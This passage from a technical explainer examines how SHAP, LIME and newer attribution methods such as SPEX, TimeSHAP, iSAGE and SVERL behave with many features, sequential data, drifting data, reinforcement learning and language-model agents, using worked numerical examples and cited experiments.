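Approximating SHAP scores can also be hard. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) studies rules such as "approve if A and B are true, or if C and D are true". It proves that, under widely believed assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a small percentage error in the SHAP scores for every such rule, or always tell which of two features has the higher score. These are worst-case results, and random sampling can still keep the absolute error small. The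 difficulty comes from tiny scores and near-ties, which are common when there are many features.

### LIME runs out of nearby samples

With many features, almost every sample that LIME draws is about equally far from the input. Suppose a sample differs from the input by an independent, normally distributed amount in each of d features, with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance then averages d and has a standard deviation of √(2d), so its relative spread is

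√(2d)/d = √(2/d)

This is 45% for ten features and 4.5% for 1,000.

The default version for tables, which measures distance by counting the features whose bins differ from the applicant's, has the same problem. If each feature has four equally common bins, a sample matches the applicant on a quarter of the features on average. With four features, 26% of samples match on at least half. With 100 features, the chance that a sample does so is about one in 15 million, so a run of 5,000 samples will almost certainly contain none. With 1,000 features, about two thirds of the samples have weights between 0.507 and 0.520, so the regression is practically unweighted.

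These weights come from a kernel whose width grows with the number of features. Keeping the width fixed causes the opposite problem, because the weight concentrates on fewer samples as features are added. In the example with normal differences, if the published kernel has a width of √10 (about 3.2), the 5,000 weighted samples carry as much information as about 4,300 equally weighted ones with ten features and about 1,200 with 100. With 1,000 features, a handful of samples determine the fit.

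LIME also has to estimate more coefficients from the same number of samples. With 5,000 equally weighted samples and the same amount of unexplained variation, each coefficient's random error is more than twice as large with 4,000 features as with a few. If there are more features than samples, ordinary least squares has no unique solution, and ridge regression gets one only by shrinking the coefficients.

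LIME's version for tabular data keeps only the largest coefficients by default, which makes this noise harder to notice. If none of the features has any effect, the largest of ten estimated coefficients will typically be 1.8 standard errors from zero, but the largest of 1,000 will be 3.4. A coefficient that far from zero would normally look like clear evidence of an effect.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists this "curse of dimensionality" among LIME's drawbacks, because LIME relies on a linear model.

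### Experiments with more features

SHAP's rankings can change a lot between runs when there are hundreds of features. Hwang and colleagues tested this on Arrhythmia, a set of 420 heart-rhythm records with 278 features. They trained two types of neural network and explained 84 test cases five times each, using 100 background records and 1,024 coalitions per run.

The top three features differed in 78% to 84% of pairs of runs, and the top feature differed in 34% to 38%. The software limited each explanation to ten features, and two runs shared only about five. In 64% to 78% of the pairs whose top three differed, a feature in one run's top three had a score of exactly zero in the other, so the difference was often more than a small change in order.

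Hwang and colleagues caution that this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having more features, since the dataset and settings also differ from their other tests. For one of the same network types, the top feature changed even more often on Give Me Some Credit, which has only ten features, than on Arrhythmia. The top-three lists did change much more often on Arrhythmia, but the limit of ten features may have contributed.

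A better test varies the number of features within the same kind of problem. Carmichael and Scheirer came closer to this with random formulas of up to 1,024 features, and found that the errors grew with the number of features. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five methods using XAI-Bench, a library of artificial datasets with known correct explanations. They report in their conference abstract, without giving figures, that explanations got worse as features were added, especially LIME's.

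Alkhonini and Fkih also found that correlation between features affected quality more than the choice of method. When correlations were high, a local surrogate method called MAPLE did better than methods based on Shapley values. Alkhonini and Fkih describe exact methods as infeasible beyond ten features, but that limit can't apply to algorithms such as Tree SHAP.

### Grouping features

Treating several features as one reduces the number of coalitions and is sometimes clearly right. Analysts often split a category such as housing into yes-or-no columns for "owns", "rents" and "lives rent-free" before training. If SHAP varied these columns separately, it could create an applicant who both owns and rents. Hwang and colleagues avoided this by having SHAP treat each category as one feature and converting it into columns afterwards.

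Images often have no obviously correct way to group pixels into patches, and the choice can change the ranking. Suppose a dog in a photograph adds 0.4 to a model's score and a ball adds 0.3. If each fits in one patch, the dog ranks first. But if the patch boundaries split the dog into four equally important parts, each part gets 0.1 and the ball ranks first.

The total for the dog is still 0.4, but totals can change when features in different groups interact. In the earlier model that outputs 1 only when three words are all present, each word has a Shapley value of 1/3. If an analyst joins the first two words into a phrase, the phrase and the third word each get 1/2, so the third word's score rises by half although neither the word nor the model has changed.

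Someone could hide the influence of an embarrassing feature by splitting it into parts that each look unimportant. Patel cites a related attack on tabular data, which shifted SHAP's scores by changing how the data represented features such as age, without changing the classifier. Anyone comparing two explanations should therefore check that both group the features in the same way.

For long texts, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) cites methods that group features by paragraph first, then by sentence or word. This saves effort if a method divides only the paragraphs with high scores. But if one sentence in a paragraph strongly raises the output and another lowers it by the same amount, the paragraph could score zero, and the method would never divide it.

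### What it means to remove a word or a patch

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. To treat some tokens as absent, SHAP and LIME have to replace or delete them. Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". When they replace "never" with a mask, a special token that marks a gap, the model's prediction changes from positive to negative. Deleting the word gives "Her acting fails to impress", which is also negative. But replacing it with "rarely" would keep the sentence positive. The word "never" could therefore get a high score or almost none, depending on the replacement.

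The effect of a mask depends on how the model was trained. BERT, an early language model, was trained to fill in masked words, so masks were common in its training data. Llama models were trained to predict the next token, so a prompt full of masks is unlike their training data. Greying out image patches has a similar drawback, because few real photographs contain grey rectangles.

Explaining a chatbot's answer also requires turning that answer into a number. Kang and colleagues measure the probability the model assigns to its original answer when they mask parts of the prompt. The scores therefore explain one wording of the answer. If masking a word leads the model to give the same answer in different words, the original wording becomes less probable, and the masked word looks important even though it didn't affect the meaning.

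Each masked version requires a separate run of the model. With the SHAP library's default budget, a 500-word prompt needs 3,048 runs if each word is one feature. At one second per run, that takes about 51 minutes.

### Finding groups of words that matter together

Scores for individual words can't show that "never fails" is positive as a phrase. Kang and colleagues report that methods such as SHAP instead attribute positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" separately. Their method, SPEX, looks for groups of words that interact. It writes the model's output as a sum with one term for each possible group:

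f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T)

Here S is the set of words present, T runs over all groups, and |S ∩ T| is the number of words in T that are present. F(T) is the *Fourier coefficient* of T, which measures how strongly the output depends on whether |S ∩ T| is odd or even.

The earlier model of negative reviews adds 0.6 if "not" and "good" both occur and 0.4 if "boring" occurs. For a review with only these three words, there are eight possible groups, and five have nonzero coefficients:

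| Group | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Empty group | 0.35 |
| "not" | −0.15 |
| "good" | −0.15 |
| "boring" | −0.20 |
| "not" and "good" | 0.15 |

With all three words present, the sum is 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 1, as it should be. If the review has 20 more words that don't affect the output, there are over eight million possible groups, but still only five nonzero coefficients. SPEX depends on this property, called *sparsity*.

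A word's Shapley value depends only on the coefficients of groups with an odd number of members. It equals −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over all such groups T that contain the word. This gives 0.3 for "not", 0.3 for "good" and 0.4 for "boring", the same scores as before. SHAP therefore leaves out the coefficient for the pair "not" and "good".

SPEX finds the large coefficients without checking every group:

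1. It queries the model with a structured set of masks, chosen so that each calculated total combines a known set of coefficients. Because few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the queries with the masks changed for selected words. This reverses the sign of some coefficients, depending on which words are in their groups.
3. It uses the pattern of signs to identify each group, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy line.
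4. It updates its estimates using the groups it has found and searches again.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX needs about 20,000 queries to find interactions of up to five words in a 100-word text, which has about 79 million possible groups of up to five words. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so a 1,000-word text needs only about 50% more queries.

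Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. They masked words or sentences at random and checked how well each explanation predicted the model's output. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more accurate than methods that score features individually, including LIME and SHAP. In one example with 128 sentences, the three-sentence group that SPEX rated most important matched the three sentences human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

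A poor result on this accuracy test doesn't mean that SHAP's scores are wrong, because SHAP is not designed to predict outputs for random masks. For the model that needs three words at once, adding up the exact Shapley values to predict each masked output gives an R² of −0.90, worse than always predicting the average, while the best linear fit has an R² of 0.43. SHAP does badly here because its scores must add up to the output for the full text, which is unusually high.

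In a case study, Kang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores, while SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible, and rewriting the puzzle without those words could test it.

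### Using a simpler model to reduce the number of queries

ProxySPEX, a method by Butler and colleagues, assumes that interactions are *hierarchical*, meaning that if three words matter together, some of the pairs and single words among them usually matter too. It masks random sets of words, records the language model's outputs, and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict those outputs from the masks. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in two of the tasks. Researchers can use the trees to answer further questions without querying the language model again.

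ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy on film reviews and captioned images with about a tenth of the queries. Computing time fell less, to about a third for the reviews and a fifth for the images. Butler and colleagues also compared ProxySPEX with Lasso, a linear surrogate similar to LIME's, on four datasets with 60 to 512 features per input. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more accurate on average and kept improving with more queries after Lasso had levelled off. Removing ProxySPEX's highest-ranked features changed the models' outputs over 20% more than removing Lasso's.

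Explaining long texts still takes many queries. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n queries for n features, which is 1,300 to 5,300 queries for a 100-word text and 9,200 to 37,000 for a 512-word text. The largest language models in these comparisons had eight billion parameters, and each query to a larger model would take more compute.

To check the hierarchy assumption, Butler and colleagues examined 20 inputs from the review and captioning tasks. They took the groups of features with the largest coefficients and removed one feature from each group at a time. More than 80% of the time, the smaller group also had one of the largest coefficients. This supports the assumption for those tasks, but 20 inputs can't establish it for language models in general.

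ProxySPEX could fail if a model's output depended only on whether exactly one of two words was present. Neither word would have any effect on average, so splitting on either one alone wouldn't improve the trees' fit. SPEX could find this pair, but Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when the output depends on too many groups. In both cases, a user can detect the problem by testing the explanation on masks that the method didn't use.

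An accurate explanation can still be hard to read. Kang and colleagues note that going through interactions by hand is slow, and few people could make sense of 200 coefficients. Converting them into one Shapley value per word shortens the explanation, but in the review example, it would again hide that "not" and "good" matter only together.

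## Why do they suit sequences and changing data poorly?

LIME and SHAP treat an input as a list of separate features and explain a single prediction by comparing that input with other data. This causes problems when the input is a long sequence, when the data or the model changes over time, and when each decision affects the inputs that follow.

### Removing one hour from a record

Suppose a hospital's model estimates a patient's risk of death from hourly readings of ten variables, such as heart rate and blood pressure, over 48 hours. If each reading counts as a feature, there are 480 features, and by default the SHAP library samples only about six coalitions per feature.

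The readings also depend strongly on one another. If a patient's heart rate is 130 at 7 pm and 9 pm, it is very unlikely to have been 80 at 8 pm. But SHAP creates this record if it treats the 8 pm reading as absent and replaces it with a value of 80 from the background data. A model that has learned to treat sudden changes as dangerous may react to the artificial dip, and SHAP then gives the 8 pm reading a score for a change that never happened. LIME's default version for tables draws each reading independently, so the heart rate in its altered records jumps from hour to hour.

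Even exact Shapley values can be unhelpful when many readings carry the same information. Suppose a model outputs 1 if the heart rate exceeded 120 at any time and 0 otherwise, and no background reading exceeds 120. If the patient's heart rate was above 120 for all 48 hours, each hour gets a Shapley value of 1/48, or about 0.02. These values are correct, but they don't show a doctor which hour was important, because no hour mattered more than the others. If all 48 hours are grouped into one feature, that feature gets a value of 1. The formula and the model are the same in both cases, so the problem is the choice of features.

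### How TimeSHAP groups time steps

The simplest remedy is to group the readings. In the hospital example, grouping them by variable gives ten features and 1,024 coalitions, few enough for an exact calculation. Grouping them by six-hour window gives eight features and 256 coalitions. Replacing a whole window also creates fewer artificial jumps than replacing single readings, though a jump can still occur wherever a kept window meets a replaced one.

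Each grouping loses detail, because a score for blood pressure doesn't show when it mattered and a score for a time window doesn't show which variable mattered. Opposite effects within a group can also cancel out, as can happen when sentences are grouped into paragraphs.

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapts Kernel SHAP to recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one event at a time and keep a running summary of it, called the *hidden state*. If an analyst applies Kernel SHAP only to the latest event, the hidden state stays fixed and the explanation leaves out all earlier events. TimeSHAP instead replaces values throughout the sequence, and can score each feature across all events or each event across all features.

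To limit the number of coalitions, TimeSHAP pools older events. It splits the sequence into an older and a more recent part and calculates the exact Shapley value of each, which takes only four coalitions. Suppose a bank's model gives an account's full history a fraud score of 0.90. The score is 0.88 if only the recent events are real, 0.02 if only the older ones are, and 0.01 if none are. The value of the older part is

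½(0.02 − 0.01) + ½(0.90 − 0.88) = 0.015

TimeSHAP splits a sequence into a recent part and an older part. It starts with only the latest event in the recent part and moves the boundary back until the older part's importance falls below a threshold set by the user, such as 0.025. It then treats all the older events as one feature.

The threshold applies to the older events' total contribution, so the pool can contain important events. If a password change three weeks ago raised the fraud score by 0.20 and years of normal payments lowered it by 0.20, the two could cancel out and be pooled, and the explanation would not show either one separately.

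TimeSHAP can also score individual *cells*, each of which is one feature of one event. In an illustration by Bento and colleagues, a sequence of 60 events with ten features has 600 cells. TimeSHAP pools the first 53 events, then identifies two of the remaining events and three of the features as important. It scores the six cells where these events and features meet and combines all the others into seven groups, which leaves 13 scores and 8,192 coalitions. This approach assumes that the important cells lie where important events and features meet.

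Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on a model that detects account takeovers at Feedzai, the company where most of them worked. For sequences that the model flagged as fraud, they could pool all but the most recent 10% of events. The latest event accounted for only 41% of the model's score on average, so explaining that event alone would have left out more than half of the score. The client's age had a notably high attribution, and a later audit confirmed that the model wrongly flagged older clients more often.

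Fraud analysts also recognised a typical takeover pattern in the explanations, with an enrolment followed by a login and then a transaction. But a list of scores can't show whether the order matters. If the model reacts only to these three events in this order, SHAP divides the credit among them, just as it would for a model that ignores the order. Better sampling wouldn't remove this limitation, because it comes from giving each event a single number. LIME's linear surrogate has the same limitation.

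TimeSHAP can also create unrealistic events, because it replaces the events it treats as absent with the average of each feature in the training data. If yes-or-no columns record the type of event, the average event could be 30% login and 70% transaction, which no real account contains.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends TimeSHAP to intensive-care models that make a new prediction at every time step. It explains each prediction using all the steps up to that time. A doctor can then see when a reading started to affect the predictions, but has to read a separate explanation for each one.

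### Tests on time-series classifiers

In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on three types of neural network and three datasets. They included two ways to estimate Shapley values, Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling, but not LIME.

Turbé and colleagues corrupted the time steps with the highest scores and measured how far the model's output fell. In such tests, the output can usually fall just because the corrupted data is unlike the training data. To avoid this, they replaced random blocks of each series with noise during training. The table shows the results for heart recordings (electrocardiograms). Higher numbers mean that a method better identified the steps the model relied on.

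| Neural network | Permutation sampling | Kernel SHAP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.348 | 0.099 | 0.088 |
| Convolutional | 0.341 | 0.025 | 0.047 |
| Transformer | 0.619 | 0.150 | 0.156 |

Permutation sampling came first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset. Kernel SHAP scored within 0.05 of a random ranking in all nine, and below it in four. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so the gap seems to come from how they estimate them rather than from Shapley values themselves. Kernel SHAP fits the scores for all time steps in one regression, and it probably had far too few coalitions to do this well. Permutation sampling required the most computation of the six methods.

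For one heart condition, permutation sampling highlighted a compact part of the signal that cardiologists also examine, while Kernel SHAP's scores were scattered. The explanation also showed that the model relied almost entirely on one lead of the recording, although doctors usually check others too.

Turbé and colleagues found that none of the methods measured the size of each step's effect well. A step with a score of 0.10 mattered more than one with 0.05, but did not necessarily account for 10% of the prediction. Exact Shapley values would also fail this test if steps repeated the same information. In the heart-rate example, removing 24 of the 48 hours removes half the total score but doesn't change the output.

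These results are averages, which can hide failures on individual series. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) therefore proposes examining how the drop in the model's output varies between series.

### Stability on longer event logs

In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) tested LIME and Kernel SHAP on records of business and hospital processes. Each record, or *trace*, lists the activities in one case in order, and a model predicts the outcome. The researchers took ten correctly classified traces from each of 22 datasets and explained every trace ten times with different random seeds.

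They first reduced each explanation to a short list by adding events in order of importance until the list was enough to determine the prediction. They then measured how similar the lists were across runs with the Variables Stability Index, which ranges from 0 to 1. With a neural network, LIME tended to be less stable on datasets with longer traces, with a rank correlation of about −0.66 between average trace length and stability. With XGBoost, the correlation was only −0.16.

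Yaacov and colleagues put LIME's instability down to the number of features, which grows with the length of the trace and the number of possible activities. This can't be the whole explanation, as the four datasets with the longest traces show:

| Dataset | Average events per trace | LIME's stability, neural network | LIME's stability, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPIC11, outcome 1 | 77 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
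| BPIC11, outcome 3 | 83 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| BPIC11, outcome 4 | 95 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| BPIC11, outcome 2 | 152 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

LIME is far more stable with XGBoost than with the neural network, even though the traces and features are the same for both. This is possibly because XGBoost relies on a few events that stand out clearly, whereas the neural network spreads its reliance over many. The four datasets also come from the same event log, so they are not independent evidence about length.

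SHAP ran out of memory on 12 of the 22 datasets, including these four. Where it ran, its stability with the neural network was at least 0.78 on the seven datasets with the fewest types of activity, but between 0.23 and 0.34 on three datasets with more than 300 types.

Yaacov and colleagues propose a rival method, AC4PM, so they have an interest in the outcome of the comparison. AC4PM looks for traces that resemble the original but lead to a different prediction, then finds the smallest set of changed events that accounts for the difference. It takes these traces from the training data and from a simulator that has learned which events tend to follow which. This addresses a weakness of LIME and SHAP, which can produce histories that make little sense, for example by deleting a patient's cardiac arrest but keeping the organ failure that caused it.

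With the neural network, AC4PM was more stable than LIME on 17 of the 22 datasets. With XGBoost, each method was more stable on 11 datasets. AC4PM is stable partly by design, because every run uses the same training traces and adds only 100 new ones. The researchers leave it to future work to test whether its explanations match a known correct answer.

### The same applicant against a new background

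When the data changes over time, an explanation can reverse even if the model, the applicant and the prediction stay the same. Suppose a linear model of creditworthiness gives income a weight of 0.02 per £1,000, and an applicant earns £45,000. Her Linear SHAP score for income depends on the background mean:

| Mean income in the background | Score for income |
|---|---|
| £40,000 | 0.02 × (45 − 40) = +0.10 |
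| £50,000 | 0.02 × (45 − 50) = −0.10 |

If the bank updates its background data after incomes have risen, her income counts against her instead of in her favour. The model's average output also rises by 0.20, so the average plus the scores still equals her prediction.

LIME's explanations for tabular data can reverse in the same way, because by default LIME takes its bins from the training data. If incomes are spread evenly from £0 to £80,000, she is in the third of four bins and the coefficient for income is about +0.27. If the bank refreshes the data and incomes now run from £10,000 to £90,000, she is in the second bin and the coefficient is about −0.27.

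The scores change because both methods describe her income relative to other people's. All four numbers are exact, so the change doesn't come from the estimators or the choice of features. A bank that keeps the old background gets scores it can compare over time, but it compares today's applicants with past ones. For a customer who asks why others were approved, recent applicants are the better comparison. Either way, the bank should record which background it used, or it won't be able to tell a change in the reference group from a change in the model.

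### Updating explanations as data arrives

Some models learn continuously, for example to forecast electricity prices or detect network intrusions. An explanation that averages over all past records mixes the model's current behaviour with behaviour it no longer shows. Recalculating the explanation from only recent records takes a lot of computation, and some of those records may still be outdated.

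Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iSAGE*, update the scores with each new record instead. Their method builds on SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide up how much the features reduce the model's average error. For each record, iSAGE adds the features one at a time in a random order and measures how much each reduces the error. It fills in absent features from a small store of past records, in which every new record replaces a random old one. It then updates the score of feature i:

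new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × latest contribution

If α is 0.01 and a feature's true importance suddenly drops from 0.30 to 0.10, the score is still about 0.17 on average after 100 records, and about 0.11 after 300. With a larger α, the scores adjust faster but are noisier.

Muschalik and colleagues compared iSAGE with the sliding-window method on artificial streams in which the correct scores changed abruptly. With frequent changes and a window of 1,000 records, the mean squared error was 0.038 for iSAGE and 0.420 for the sliding window, even though the sliding window used 20 times as many model evaluations. With infrequent changes, the errors were 0.013 and 0.078. The sliding window sometimes reached the new scores sooner but was much less accurate during the changes.

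On real electricity data, iSAGE showed that the model had begun to use a price feature that had no values for roughly the first 20,000 records. A plot of the model's accuracy alone would not have shown this. In a simulated water network, iSAGE's scores made it easy to identify a faulty pressure sensor.

Part of the trouble with changing data comes from the estimator, and incremental updates can fix that part. But iSAGE explains the model's overall error, not individual predictions, so it can't be used to show a refused applicant what counted against her. It also requires the true outcome of each record. An electricity company learns the actual price quickly, but a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults.

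### Changing attributions as a warning

If attributions change when the data does, a bank can use them to monitor its model. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) proposes a detector that doesn't need the outcomes. It calculates SHAP scores for held-out records from the original population and for new records, then trains a second model to tell the two sets of scores apart. If the second model does no better than chance, the detector reports no shift. If it does better, its coefficients show which features' scores have changed.

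*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example in which the data change but the distribution of predictions does not. The model is x₁ + x₂. In the training data, x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. The predictions run from 1 to 3 in both cases. However, with the training data as background, the scores for x₁ move from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5.

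The warning works only if the bank keeps the old background. If the bank also updated the background, the new scores for x₁ would again lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the detector would not flag the shift. A bank that uses recent applicants as the background when explaining decisions to customers therefore needs a second, fixed background for monitoring.

Monitoring the inputs directly would also have caught the swap, but monitoring SHAP scores has the advantage of filtering out changes that don't affect the model. When Mougan and colleagues shifted a feature that had no effect on the outcome, tests on the inputs detected the shift, while the SHAP scores and predictions did not change detectably.

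In another test, the outcome was the product of two features plus a little noise, and the researchers raised the correlation between the features from 0 to 0.2. Tests on each feature separately found no change, but the distributions of SHAP scores clearly differed. With 50,000 records in each set, even a small difference would be obvious. Tests on the model's predictions also detected the change, though they couldn't show which features were responsible.

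Mougan and colleagues also trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether people's commutes took more than 20 minutes. They compared its SHAP scores on that data with its scores on 2018 data from California and other parts of the United States. The scores changed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference.

The detector misses changes in how the inputs relate to the outcome. If people with the same incomes and debts as before start to default more often, the inputs, the model and the SHAP scores stay the same while the predictions get worse. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that their method can't predict how much accuracy a model will lose. An alarm means the model is handling different cases, which may or may not do any harm.

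### When each decision changes the next input

Suppose a bank's system raises a customer's credit limit, she borrows more, and six months later the system refuses her a loan because of her debt. SHAP would correctly attribute the refusal to debt, but it would give the earlier decision no score, because that decision isn't one of the model's features. An explanation of the earlier decision would also leave out the refusal, because it covers only why the system raised the limit.

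Systems trained by *reinforcement learning* face this problem at every step. Such a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximise its total reward over time, its *return*. Beechey and colleagues developed SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) to separate the questions a user might ask. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes three kinds of score:

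- *Behaviour* scores show how each feature affects the agent's choice of action.
- *Outcome* scores show how each feature affects the return the agent can expect.
- *Prediction* scores show how each feature affects an estimate of that return.

All three use the Shapley formula and differ only in the value function. For behaviour, a coalition's value is the probability that the agent takes the action when it observes only the coalition's features. For outcomes, it is the agent's expected return under the same restriction.

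A feature's behaviour and outcome scores can be very different. For example, a delivery robot might make two decisions, each based on a single feature. It uses the colour of a signpost to choose between two equally good routes, and its battery level to decide whether to recharge. It earns 10 points for a successful delivery and loses 90 for running out of power.

| Feature | Chance of the chosen action, without and with the feature | Behaviour score | Expected return, without and with the feature | Outcome score |
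|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signpost colour | 0.50 and 1.00 | 0.50 | 10 and 10 | 0 |
| Battery level | 0.90 and 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 and 10 | 10 |

Without the battery reading, the robot would fail to recharge 10% of the time, and its expected return would be 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. The signpost makes no difference to how well the robot does, but someone who saw only the behaviour scores would think it mattered five times as much as the battery.

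Earlier researchers had applied Shapley values to reinforcement learning without always distinguishing these questions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) shows that applying the usual method to an agent's estimate of its return is equivalent to computing the marginal version of SVERL's prediction scores. These scores describe what the agent expects, which can be wrong. The problem therefore lies in the choice of output to explain. Shapley values can account for long-run consequences if the value function includes them, but they are then harder to estimate because each coalition's value is an average over many possible futures.

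### AI agents that work in many steps

Language models can also act as agents, for instance by searching websites, calling other software and changing their plans as results come in. When such an agent fails, its developers usually want to know which step went wrong.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web tasks, using two OpenAI models from 2025. Another language model read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had broken any of six rules, such as keeping track of the current situation or choosing the right tool. The researchers then trained a logistic regression to predict success on the airline tasks from these six judgements and explained it with SHAP.

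SHAP gave following the user's intent the highest average absolute score (0.47), ahead of keeping track of the situation (0.42) and using tools correctly (0.42). In the judgements themselves, agents had lost track of the situation in 53% of failed airline runs but only 19% of successful ones. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that SHAP can summarise what tends to accompany failure across many runs but can't locate the fault in a particular run, and that developers need to examine the record of each run.

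The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment is not a fair test of SHAP. SHAP explained the logistic regression, not the agent, and the six judgements used as features don't record when anything happened, so no method could have found the faulty step from them. The numbers are also uncertain, because the paper reports 28 successes among the 50 airline runs, while its percentages for the six rules imply 31.

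A fairer test would use the parts of the run as features. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (August 2026) sets up such a benchmark. An explanation method has to rank the parts of a run, including user messages, tool results and items in the agent's memory, by how much they contributed to a particular behaviour. The benchmark then compares this ranking with annotations of the parts that did contribute.

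Applying SHAP to such a run would raise the same difficulty as the missing hour in the patient's record. If an analyst deletes a search result but keeps the later steps, the agent may quote a price that no longer appears in the run. If the analyst instead lets the agent continue from the deletion, it may take a different path that lacks some of the later parts, so those parts can't be scored. Rerunning the agent is also slow. For a run with 40 parts, the SHAP library's default budget is 2,128 coalitions, which would take about 71 hours at two minutes per rerun.
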